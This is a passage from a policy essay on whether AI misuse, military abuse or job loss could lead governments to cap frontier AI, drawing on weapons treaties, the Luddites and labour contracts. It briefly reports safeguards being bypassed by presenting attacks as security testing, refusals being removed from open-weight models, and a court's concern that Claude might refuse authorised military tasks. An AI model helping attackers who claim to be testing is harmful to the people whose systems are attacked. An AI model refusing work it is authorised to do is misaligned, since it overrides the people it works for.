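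Developers are now more worried about people who already have skills and money. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" risk in biology since July 2025, at first as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that they would help novices make known weapons. Under both companies' rules, these findings lead to stronger safeguards but don't by themselves stop development.

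### What a mass-casualty attack might change

Past attacks suggest that even many deaths wouldn't automatically turn people against a whole technology. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained chemists, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Japan quickly banned making or possessing sarin, and the courts sentenced the cult's leaders to death, but nobody seriously proposed limiting advances in chemistry.

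Misuse can lead governments to ban the tool as well as blame the user, at least when most people can live without the tool. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's governments had agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and they later bought back about 650,000 guns. However, the ban only covered civilian ownership, and armies kept buying better rifles. A similar response to AI would take the most capable models away from the public while companies and governments went on developing them.

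A biological attack would probably create more pressure for a cap if investigators found that the attacker couldn't have succeeded without a particular AI model. That would be difficult to prove. An outbreak can look natural for weeks, and people still dispute how COVID-19 began. The attacker might have used a textbook, a colleague and three models. Even if the records were good, the developer could say that someone had bypassed its safeguards, which would focus attention on the safeguards rather than on a cap. Several attacks by unconnected amateurs who had all relied on AI would be much harder to dismiss.

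### Screening, refusals and liability

Screened access is the remedy most like the anthrax laws. A company checks its customers' identities and reserves its most dangerous capabilities for approved users. This can leave useful work largely undisturbed, but it works only if criminals can't use an approved user's identity. Amazon found thieves stealing credentials for AI services and using them to pay for the AI that searched for more credentials, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Screening also can't stop a trusted insider, as the FBI's account of the anthrax letters suggests.

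Having the model refuse dangerous requests is cheaper and applies to every user. Refusals work best when almost nobody has a good reason to ask. In cybersecurity, a defender testing a bank's systems and a criminal trying to rob it may ask for the same thing. Refusing both makes the bank less secure, but if the model helps anyone who claims to be testing, the criminal can get help by making the same claim.

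Liability would let victims sue a developer whose carelessness contributed to an attack. This could give companies a strong reason to test their models before release and to delay release if necessary. But American courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's crime, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter an anonymous developer or a company abroad. The damage from a pandemic would also exceed what any AI company could pay.

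None of these three remedies is a cap, although together they could raise costs enough to delay a few releases.

### Published weights can't be recalled

These remedies mostly fail for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A user can run such a model on private hardware, where no company sees the requests, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can't cancel the user's account or fix copies that people have already downloaded.

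ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, shows how a tool can remain available after its developer withdraws it, although it is published code and not a model. The developer withdrew it on 8 October because of attacks that used it, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that in November the security firm Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool's control panel, 1,608 of them still publicly accessible. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were capable and cheap and had no observable safeguards when users presented an attack as security testing (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026).

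A government that waits for a disaster before restricting open-weight models will be too late to control the model that caused it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models for evidence of danger instead of restricting them. That is sensible if danger grows slowly and early misuse is mild, but if the first clear evidence is a mass-casualty attack, monitoring can only help with later models. A regulator would therefore have to test models before release, with their refusals removed, because some people will use them that way.

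A limit on open-weight release wouldn't be a cap, because companies could still train the same model and sell access to it. There may also be ways to publish weights more safely. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous biological material from the text used to train small models, and found that the models still lacked that knowledge after far more retraining than it takes to undo ordinary safeguards. The models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is also less promising for hacking, because dangerous knowledge there overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

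Only a cap would stop developers from creating the dangerous capability. If open-weight developers tend to catch up with the leading companies, anyone will later be able to download a model as capable as today's closed ones. This is probably the strongest misuse argument for a cap. But a cap would not affect models already published, and it would have to bind developers in China as well as the United States.

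### Would a cap disarm the defenders?

The same skills that let AI break into software also help people repair it. Researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws before any known large-scale attack, and an OpenAI programme led the team that wrote the fixes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* that AI may have prevented a worse disaster, and that defenders need better tools than attackers have. It worries that public hostility will push policymakers towards bans on development.

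This is a serious objection to a cap that only some countries accept, since attackers could end up with the better models. It is a less convincing argument for releasing every model widely, because defenders could get a new model first and have some months to fix flaws before anyone else could use it. A cap that everyone observed could also help defenders. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. If models were held at one level, defenders could eventually fix most of the flaws those models can find. If every new model finds flaws that the last one missed, each release delays the peak.

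Fixing flaws may now be harder than finding them. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Each repair needs testing because it can break something else, as the NSA discovered. A better model would mostly give such an organisation more repairs to make, unless it could also test and install them safely.

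## Could military abuse of AI lead to limits?

Governments usually want to stop criminals from misusing AI, but when an army or a security service abuses it, the government that would have to write the limit is also the user. Other governments, the companies that supply the technology and their staff may object, but the government using it will often be able to veto a limit.

### Targeting, surveillance and repression

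In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call described Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to find suspected militants in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told them that Lavender had scored residents on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as possible targets. The officers said that a check on a sample found about 10% of its choices wrong, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army acknowledged having a database for comparing intelligence but denied that an AI system identified militants, and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

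Outsiders can't check how much officers relied on the scores or how many people died because of errors. If the officers' account is accurate, though, human approval meant very little. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, although the army didn't attack everyone on the list.

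There is less evidence of weapons attacking without any human approval. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that they could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in that attack or killed anyone, and the manufacturer said an operator had to authorise each attack. By August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was describing autonomous weapons as "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

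The best-documented recent case of military mass surveillance involves Microsoft. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud service. Their sources said the recordings had helped the army choose bombing targets. Microsoft's own review found evidence for parts of the story, but the company hadn't looked at the stored data, so it couldn't confirm or rule out the claim about targets. In September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article.

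China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang is the clearest case of a state using such technology against its own citizens, although police ran most of the system. Leaked documents show that a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706 on criminal charges. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China says the centres were vocational schools that prevented terrorism. The total number of detainees is in dispute.

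Human Rights Watch examined the app that Xinjiang's police used with this platform and found that many of the rules were simple, such as investigating someone who drove a car registered to another person. Lavender and the phone recordings didn't depend on a frontier model either, so a cap on frontier AI would have prevented none of these abuses. The best argument for a cap here is that it could prevent later ones. A government can record everyone's calls today but can't employ enough people to listen to them all, and more capable AI could do the listening.

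### What the weapons bans left alone

On 22 April 1915 the German army released chlorine gas at Ypres in Belgium. An 1899 declaration had banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, but the Germans opened cylinders and let the wind carry the gas. Both sides later used gas, which killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries keep making and storing them. Many countries reserved the right to retaliate with them.

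Chemical weapons then became much deadlier. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for better insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the Second World War but never used it in battle, perhaps because it feared retaliation. Governments didn't agree on a treaty banning the production and possession of chemical weapons until 1993. Even that treaty defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, so a factory may make chlorine to treat drinking water but not to fill shells.

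The 1995 ban on blinding lasers came before any army had used them widely. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and later developed much more powerful ones to shoot down drones. The ban was easy to accept because few commanders thought they needed to blind soldiers.

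The 1997 landmine treaty banned a weapon that armies were using in large numbers. The Red Cross estimated in the mid-1990s that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. Talks that required consensus had produced only weak restrictions in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines that explode when someone steps on or approaches them. The treaty still allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, so it is close to the human-control rule that campaigners want for autonomous weapons.

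The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, joined but had left by February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty probably saved many lives, but these countries gave up the ban once they thought they might need the weapon.

Chemists, laser physicists and explosives engineers could continue their research under all of these treaties. Campaigners had no reason to demand limits on that research, because they could describe the injury they wanted to prevent and the device that caused it. A comparable AI treaty would ban certain weapons without restricting general-purpose models.

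### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the blinding-laser ban. It has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its 2021 review conference agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

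GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Lavender would fall outside this description because it recommended people as targets for officers to approve and didn't fire weapons. So an army could comply with rules based on this text even if its officers approved a target every 20 seconds.

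The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires human control and judgement, says commanders must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and covers responsibility when something goes wrong. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

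Hours before the report's adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that its definition depended on what a weapon was capable of doing, whatever its designers had intended. This is sensibly broader than the laser ban, because a software update alone might turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous one. But "capable" here means able to choose and attack targets, so this wouldn't be a capability cap on AI. In the same United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that the report shouldn't affect legitimate research and development or become the basis for a binding treaty.

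Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That is possible, since a machine doesn't panic or want revenge, but hard to test while armies keep the relevant records secret. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported before the September agreement that the United States also opposed the planned rules. China welcomed the text but committed itself to very little, asking for a next step that everyone could accept.

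Most governments wanted to go further. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to base negotiations on the experts' text. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then formally proposed starting them at the convention's review conference in November.

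The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

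Both descriptions are fair. After more than ten years, the members have agreed to develop an instrument, which could still be binding. But a country that opposes a treaty can block it in 2028. Supporters could leave the convention's talks and negotiate separately, as Canada and its partners did over landmines, but the main producers of these weapons probably wouldn't join the resulting treaty.

The Red Cross wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of other autonomous weapons. Even if governments did all of this, frontier AI wouldn't slow much, because the rules would limit what arms manufacturers could build but OpenAI could still train its next model.

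### Employees and suppliers

Employees can sometimes restrict military AI faster than diplomats can. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone footage. When Google's staff learned in 2018 that their company was helping, about 4,000 signed a letter demanding that it stop, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

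This was a victory over a large company, but it didn't stop Maven. Other contractors took over the work, including the data-analysis company Palantir, and Maven spread through the American armed forces. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments support national security. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

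The next major dispute was over Anthropic's contract. The company wanted to bar the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors would have had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Within about a day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work and said the agreement contained similar limits.

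Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. In her order, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she called the measures "illegal and baseless". She found that the government was retaliating against the company for publicly criticising its views, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

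The other case, in Washington, concerned a different rule on supply-chain risks. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but that this rule depended on what Anthropic did rather than its motives. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies could still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

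Both courts decided how far the government could go in punishing a supplier that refused to help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, not whether the military may use AI for those purposes. Anthropic had not proposed to stop improving Claude, so even a complete victory would have produced only a contract restricting how Claude could be used.

Lin also noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Officials later kept discussing work with the company on its newer Mythos model. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the break. A government that depends this heavily on a model is unlikely to want the next version delayed.

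### Outrage against military value

Military abuse could still help the case for a cap by uniting people who otherwise have little in common. Guterres, Pope Leo XIV and the Red Cross have all called for limits on autonomous weapons, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. If they joined voters worried about jobs and researchers worried about losing control of AI, the coalition would be much larger. Congress may also uncover more abuses. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to examine how the Pentagon uses AI in military planning and what limits apply (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

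But governments tend to protect their own uses of a technology even when they agree it is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police, but it exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Abuse by a foreign government can also become a reason to compete harder. In 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang. The blacklist restricted their access to American technology but did not stop American companies from building more capable AI.

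Secrecy makes military failures less likely to become focusing events. In December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship carrying mustard gas. The Allies had brought the gas in case Germany used chemical weapons first. They kept it secret, so doctors didn't know at first what they were treating, and some patients stayed in contaminated clothes. The gas injured more than 600 military personnel and killed at least 83, as well as an unknown number of civilians. A faulty AI targeting system would be easier to hide, because its victims would look like those of any other air strike. Outside investigators could read transcripts from OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but few armies would give them a similar record of a bombing campaign.

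The evidence suggests that military value protects AI development. Outrage has led to bans on particular weapons and made companies cancel contracts, but militaries have usually found other suppliers. None of these cases limited the underlying science, and the countries with the most advanced weapons often rejected even the narrow bans. Military abuse seems less likely than an accident to lead to a capability cap, because the institution responsible for the harm has the strongest reason to keep the technology.

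The exception would be an AI system that endangered the government using it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was non-binding and required little of them, but it shows that rivals can accept a rule when both fear the same failure. If an autonomous system nearly started a war that neither government wanted, they might agree to limit the capabilities of such systems as well as their use, provided they believed better safeguards couldn't fix the problem.

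## Has job loss ever made governments hold back machines?

Governments have sometimes feared labour-saving machines, because workers who lose their income may riot. In early modern Europe, town councils and emperors banned some of these machines for decades. By 1812, though, the British government was sending soldiers to protect such machines.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey attributes this change to a shift in political power. Before industrialisation, he argues, a ruler had little to gain from a machine that replaced craftsmen, and much to lose if they revolted. By the late eighteenth century, British merchants and manufacturers had gained influence in Parliament, and the government feared foreign competition more than a revolt by its own weavers. If Frey is right, resistance to machines succeeds where the people who would lose from them hold political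 power. Workers who fear AI might then do better than the machine-breakers of 1812, most of whom couldn't vote.

### Ribbon looms and stocking frames

Weavers in much of Europe fought the ribbon loom, on which one person could make several ribbons at once. According to a famous story, which may be a legend, the authorities in Danzig had its inventor secretly killed because they feared the loom would put too many people out of work. Wiser Today (2011) dates the invention to 1579, while another version places it about 50 years earlier.

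The bans on the ribbon loom are better documented. Leiden's council prohibited it after ribbon weavers rioted, Cologne banned it in 1676, and an imperial edict of 1685 extended the ban to all of Germany. Hamburg's senate ordered the loom burned in public. The emperor renewed the edict in 1719, and Saxony didn't openly allow the loom until 1765.

But the authorities couldn't keep the loom out everywhere. The Dutch government allowed it under certain conditions in 1661. Around 1670, weavers in Basel, beyond the emperor's control, copied a Dutch design and gained an edge over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. A German town that obeyed the edict protected its weavers from the machine, but they still had to compete with Swiss ribbons unless the town kept those out too.

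Many craftsmen belonged to guilds, associations with a legal monopoly on their trade in a town. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes how guilds lobbied against new devices, forbade their members to use new processes and boycotted goods from places that used forbidden techniques. Rulers supported guilds because guilds lent them money, helped to collect taxes and mobilised political support. A ban cost consumers and would-be competitors a great deal in total, but these groups found it hard to organise, while a small number of guild members each gained a lot. Ogilvie's account fits Frey's argument, though it gives money at least as much weight as the fear of revolt. The alliance between rulers and guilds weakened earlier in England and the Low Countries, where parliaments limited the privileges that rulers could grant and governments found other ways to tax and borrow.

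Guilds often pushed new techniques elsewhere instead of stopping them. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy was in small enclaves without guilds. Guilds also trained people in the skills that new machines required. In a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), Ulrich Pfister argues that this training helped the ribbon loom spread, even though guild members might resist it.

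Nuremberg's council came closer to suppressing an invention. In the sixteenth century it rewarded a man named Spaichi for a new lathe, then made him promise not to sell it outside his craft. *Wiser Today* adds that the council later offered to buy the lathe if he would suppress it, and finally threatened to imprison anyone who sold one.

The most famous story of a ruler blocking a machine is about William Lee's stocking frame, a knitting machine usually dated to 1589. In the traditional version, which *William Lee (1563-1614)* from Christ's College, Cambridge repeats, Elizabeth I refused him a patent. Popular retellings add that she was afraid of turning hand knitters into beggars. The evidence for this is poor. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) reports that the first document to mention Lee is a partnership agreement of June 1600. A county history of 1677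 describes Lee or his brother working the loom before the queen, but the passage that Woodborough's Heritage quotes mentions no refusal. An 1831 account, which appears in Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019), does describe a refusal, but it says the machine disappointed the queen because it made woollen stockings instead of silk ones.

Refusing Lee a patent would have denied him a monopoly, but it wouldn't have stopped him from using his frame. London's Weavers' Company, a guild, admitted him in 1609 and expected him to pay £1 for each machine he set up. Lee later moved to France, but other people kept improving the frame in England. Costume Historian gives totals of 700 English frames in 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714.

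### The Luddites and the law

By 1811 the craftsmen who worked Lee's frame were under threat themselves. The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who broke frames at night and issued threats in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. They mostly accepted the frame itself but were angry with employers who used wide frames to make cheap, badly finished stockings and hired people who had never served an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire, by contrast, the men who trimmed woollen cloth attacked shearing frames that could replace them.

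Machine-breaking was already an old tactic. History Cooperative describes outbreaks in Lancashire and the Midlands from 1778 to 1780, and a 1792 attack in which handloom weavers burned down a Manchester factory containing 24 power looms.

Workers had also turned to the law for protection. An act from the early 1550s banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth, and in the early 1800s cloth workers asked Parliament to enforce it. Parliament instead suspended the old woollen laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. In 1812 the Nottinghamshire knitters backed a bill to regulate their trade, which the Commons passed and the Lords rejected. Their main organiser, Gravener Henson, later wrote the 1831 account of Lee and the queen.

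In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking a stocking or lace frame from 14 years in a penal colony to death. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, arguing that the knitters were desperate and that hanging them would solve nothing. The government also sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Some Nottinghamshire employers had briefly raised pay, but the Luddites never won a law against a machine. Most of them had no vote, and Parliament had made trade unions illegal, so their defeat fits Frey's argument.

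Economists and historians disagree about how much lasting unemployment the machines caused. Schneider notes in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that many, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, doubt that technology has ever caused it on a large scale. If they are right, resistance may have faded partly because most people eventually found other work. Some of the best evidence that the availability of other work affects resistance comes from farm labourers.

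### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income before machines took over the work. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties by 1832, including arson and attacks on the authorities. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. Threatening letters were signed by a fictional "Captain Swing".

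Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. They compared this record with reports of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

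That difference could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a kind of natural experiment. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soil. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with no heavy soil. Parishes with more heavy soil had similar levels of unrest to others before 1830, but fewer incidents during the Swing riots.

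By this method, each additional machine that a parish had because of its soil led to about 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler analysis. The larger figure is hard to take literally because the records seem to have missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever advertised one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per real machine, still large given the average of only 0.3 riots per parish.

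The effect also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in more distant ones. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well on smaller groups of parishes.

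The authorities crushed the riots with soldiers, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. Of those condemned, 19 were hanged, and the government transported nearly 500 people to Australia. Even so, the labourers may have achieved more than the Luddites. Some magistrates advised farmers to give up their machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told the magistrates to stop. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

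The abstract of an earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the riots. The published article doesn't repeat this claim, so it is only weak evidence. Farmers may also have had little reason to buy machines while many cheap labourers were looking for winter work. At most, the rioters made some farmers afraid to use a machine that remained legal.

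### Machine hours and job guarantees

By the 1930s American workers could vote, and Congress was more willing to help them. In July 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a code for the cotton textile industry, the first under a new law that let industries write binding rules on wages, hours and competition. The code limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week, so a loom could run for at most 80 hours a week. This was a direct national limit on the use of machines, but mill owners wanted it too, because they had been producing more cloth than they could sell at a profit and none wanted to cut back alone.

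The code did little about the "stretch-out", in which employers made each worker tend more machines. Hundreds of thousands of textile workers went on strike in September 1934, partly over this. The Supreme Court ended the codes in May 1935 for reasons unrelated to machinery. In a case about a Brooklyn poultry business, it ruled unanimously that Congress had given the president too much power to make law and had exceeded its own authority over commerce. Congress passed new national rules on wages and hours in 1938, but these did not stop mills from running their looms all night.

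Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast had one of the country's strongest unions, but it agreed to make mechanisation easier in exchange for money and job security. The union had long enforced rules that required large gangs and sometimes made men handle the same cargo more than once. In October 1960 its leader, Harry Bridges, agreed that employers could drop many of these rules and introduce new machinery. In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of mechanisation. They also agreed to pay $29 million over about five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income. Casual workers had much less protection. Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s that dockworkers hardly needed the income guarantee.

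### Screenwriters and dockworkers

Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023, partly because they feared that studios would use AI to write scripts. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI-generated text does not count as a writer's work or as source material. A studio therefore can't reduce a writer's pay and credit by treating the writer as someone who adapted an AI draft. It can't require a writer to use AI, and it must say when material it provides is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

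The contract didn't stop anyone from building better AI. The two sides left open whether companies could train models on writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to challenge such training. The agreement bound only the studios that signed it, for a term ending in May 2026.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won a stricter rule on machines. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that raised pay by about 62%. It bans fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Ports may still introduce semi-automated cranes, but only after employers and the union agree on staffing and job protections. Employers reportedly promised to add at least one job for each new crane. The ban expires with the contract in September 2030 unless the two sides renew it.

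### Was it political power?

The dockworkers' success partly supports Frey. In December 2024, during the talks, Donald Trump publicly backed the union and said that automation would save too little money to justify the harm to workers. But the union's main strength was economic, because a strike could close ports that handle about half of America's containerised imports. The screenwriters had few votes and still won by refusing to write. The Swing rioters had neither votes nor a union, but they may have delayed the threshing machine by frightening farmers. If "political power" covers votes, strikes, guild loans and arson, Frey's argument can explain almost any outcome afterwards but is much less useful for predicting one.

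*Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2018) explains the end of guild resistance differently, by competition between towns. In the model, a machine lets a town's industry win customers from other towns, and craftsmen resist it until the extra profits can make up for their lower earnings. An isolated town has no outside customers to win, so its industry can't earn enough to compensate the craftsmen. The model predicts the timing of Britain's Industrial Revolution fairly well, though many other things changed in the same period. The paper also finds that English towns facing stronger competition from other towns produced more patents.

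The Pacific agreement of 1960 looks a lot like this model, because employers shared their gains with the people who could have blocked the machines. However, Desmet and colleagues also count private guards and lobbying for troops as ways industry used its profits to overcome resistance. Workers would see a large difference between receiving a pension and facing troops. Frey's argument is more useful here, because political power probably helps determine whether workers are compensated or suppressed by force.

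Frey argues that twentieth-century workers accepted most machines, even though they had the vote, because many of those machines made them more productive and created well-paid jobs. That is plausible, and it fits the evidence from the Swing riots that workers protest less when they can find other work. If he is right, political power isn't enough to hold back machines unless a large group of people expects to lose from them.

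### Stopping a machine and stopping an invention

In nearly all of these cases, workers limited how employers in one trade or place could use a machine, while engineers elsewhere could keep improving it. The lathe in Nuremberg and the inventor's death in Danzig, if it happened, are partial exceptions. A contract that keeps AI out of a writers' room also restricts only how AI is used.

Restrictions on use could still slow development indirectly. If enough trades refused to use AI, developers would earn less and might spend less on the next model. The only evidence in these cases that resistance to a machine can discourage invention more widely is a weak claim that patenting slowed after the Swing riots.

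AI companies would also be harder to discourage than the makers of older machines. A ribbon-loom builder could sell only to ribbon makers, so a ban in that trade threatened the whole business. An AI company that can't sell to Hollywood can sell the same model to banks, hospitals and software firms. Its income would fall by much only if workers resisted in many trades at once, including trades where AI was raising some workers' pay.

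## Is AI taking jobs, and does that make people want a slowdown?

Everyone in a village could see that threshing machines had taken away much of a farm labourer's winter income, but AI's effect on American jobs is much harder to see. In November 2026 the United States lost 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected it to gain 90,000. But unemployment fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*.

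Unemployment is low partly because the workforce is shrinking, as more people retire and fewer immigrants arrive. But if AI were putting large numbers of office staff out of work, the sectors that employ them should be losing jobs. ABC Color's *EE.UU. destruyó 6.000 empleos en noviembre y el paro cae una décima* (2026) reports that employment in information and in professional and business services barely changed in November.

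The AI boom has also created manual jobs, and the people who hold them have a reason to oppose a slowdown. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because companies were building so many data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026).

### Young workers in exposed jobs

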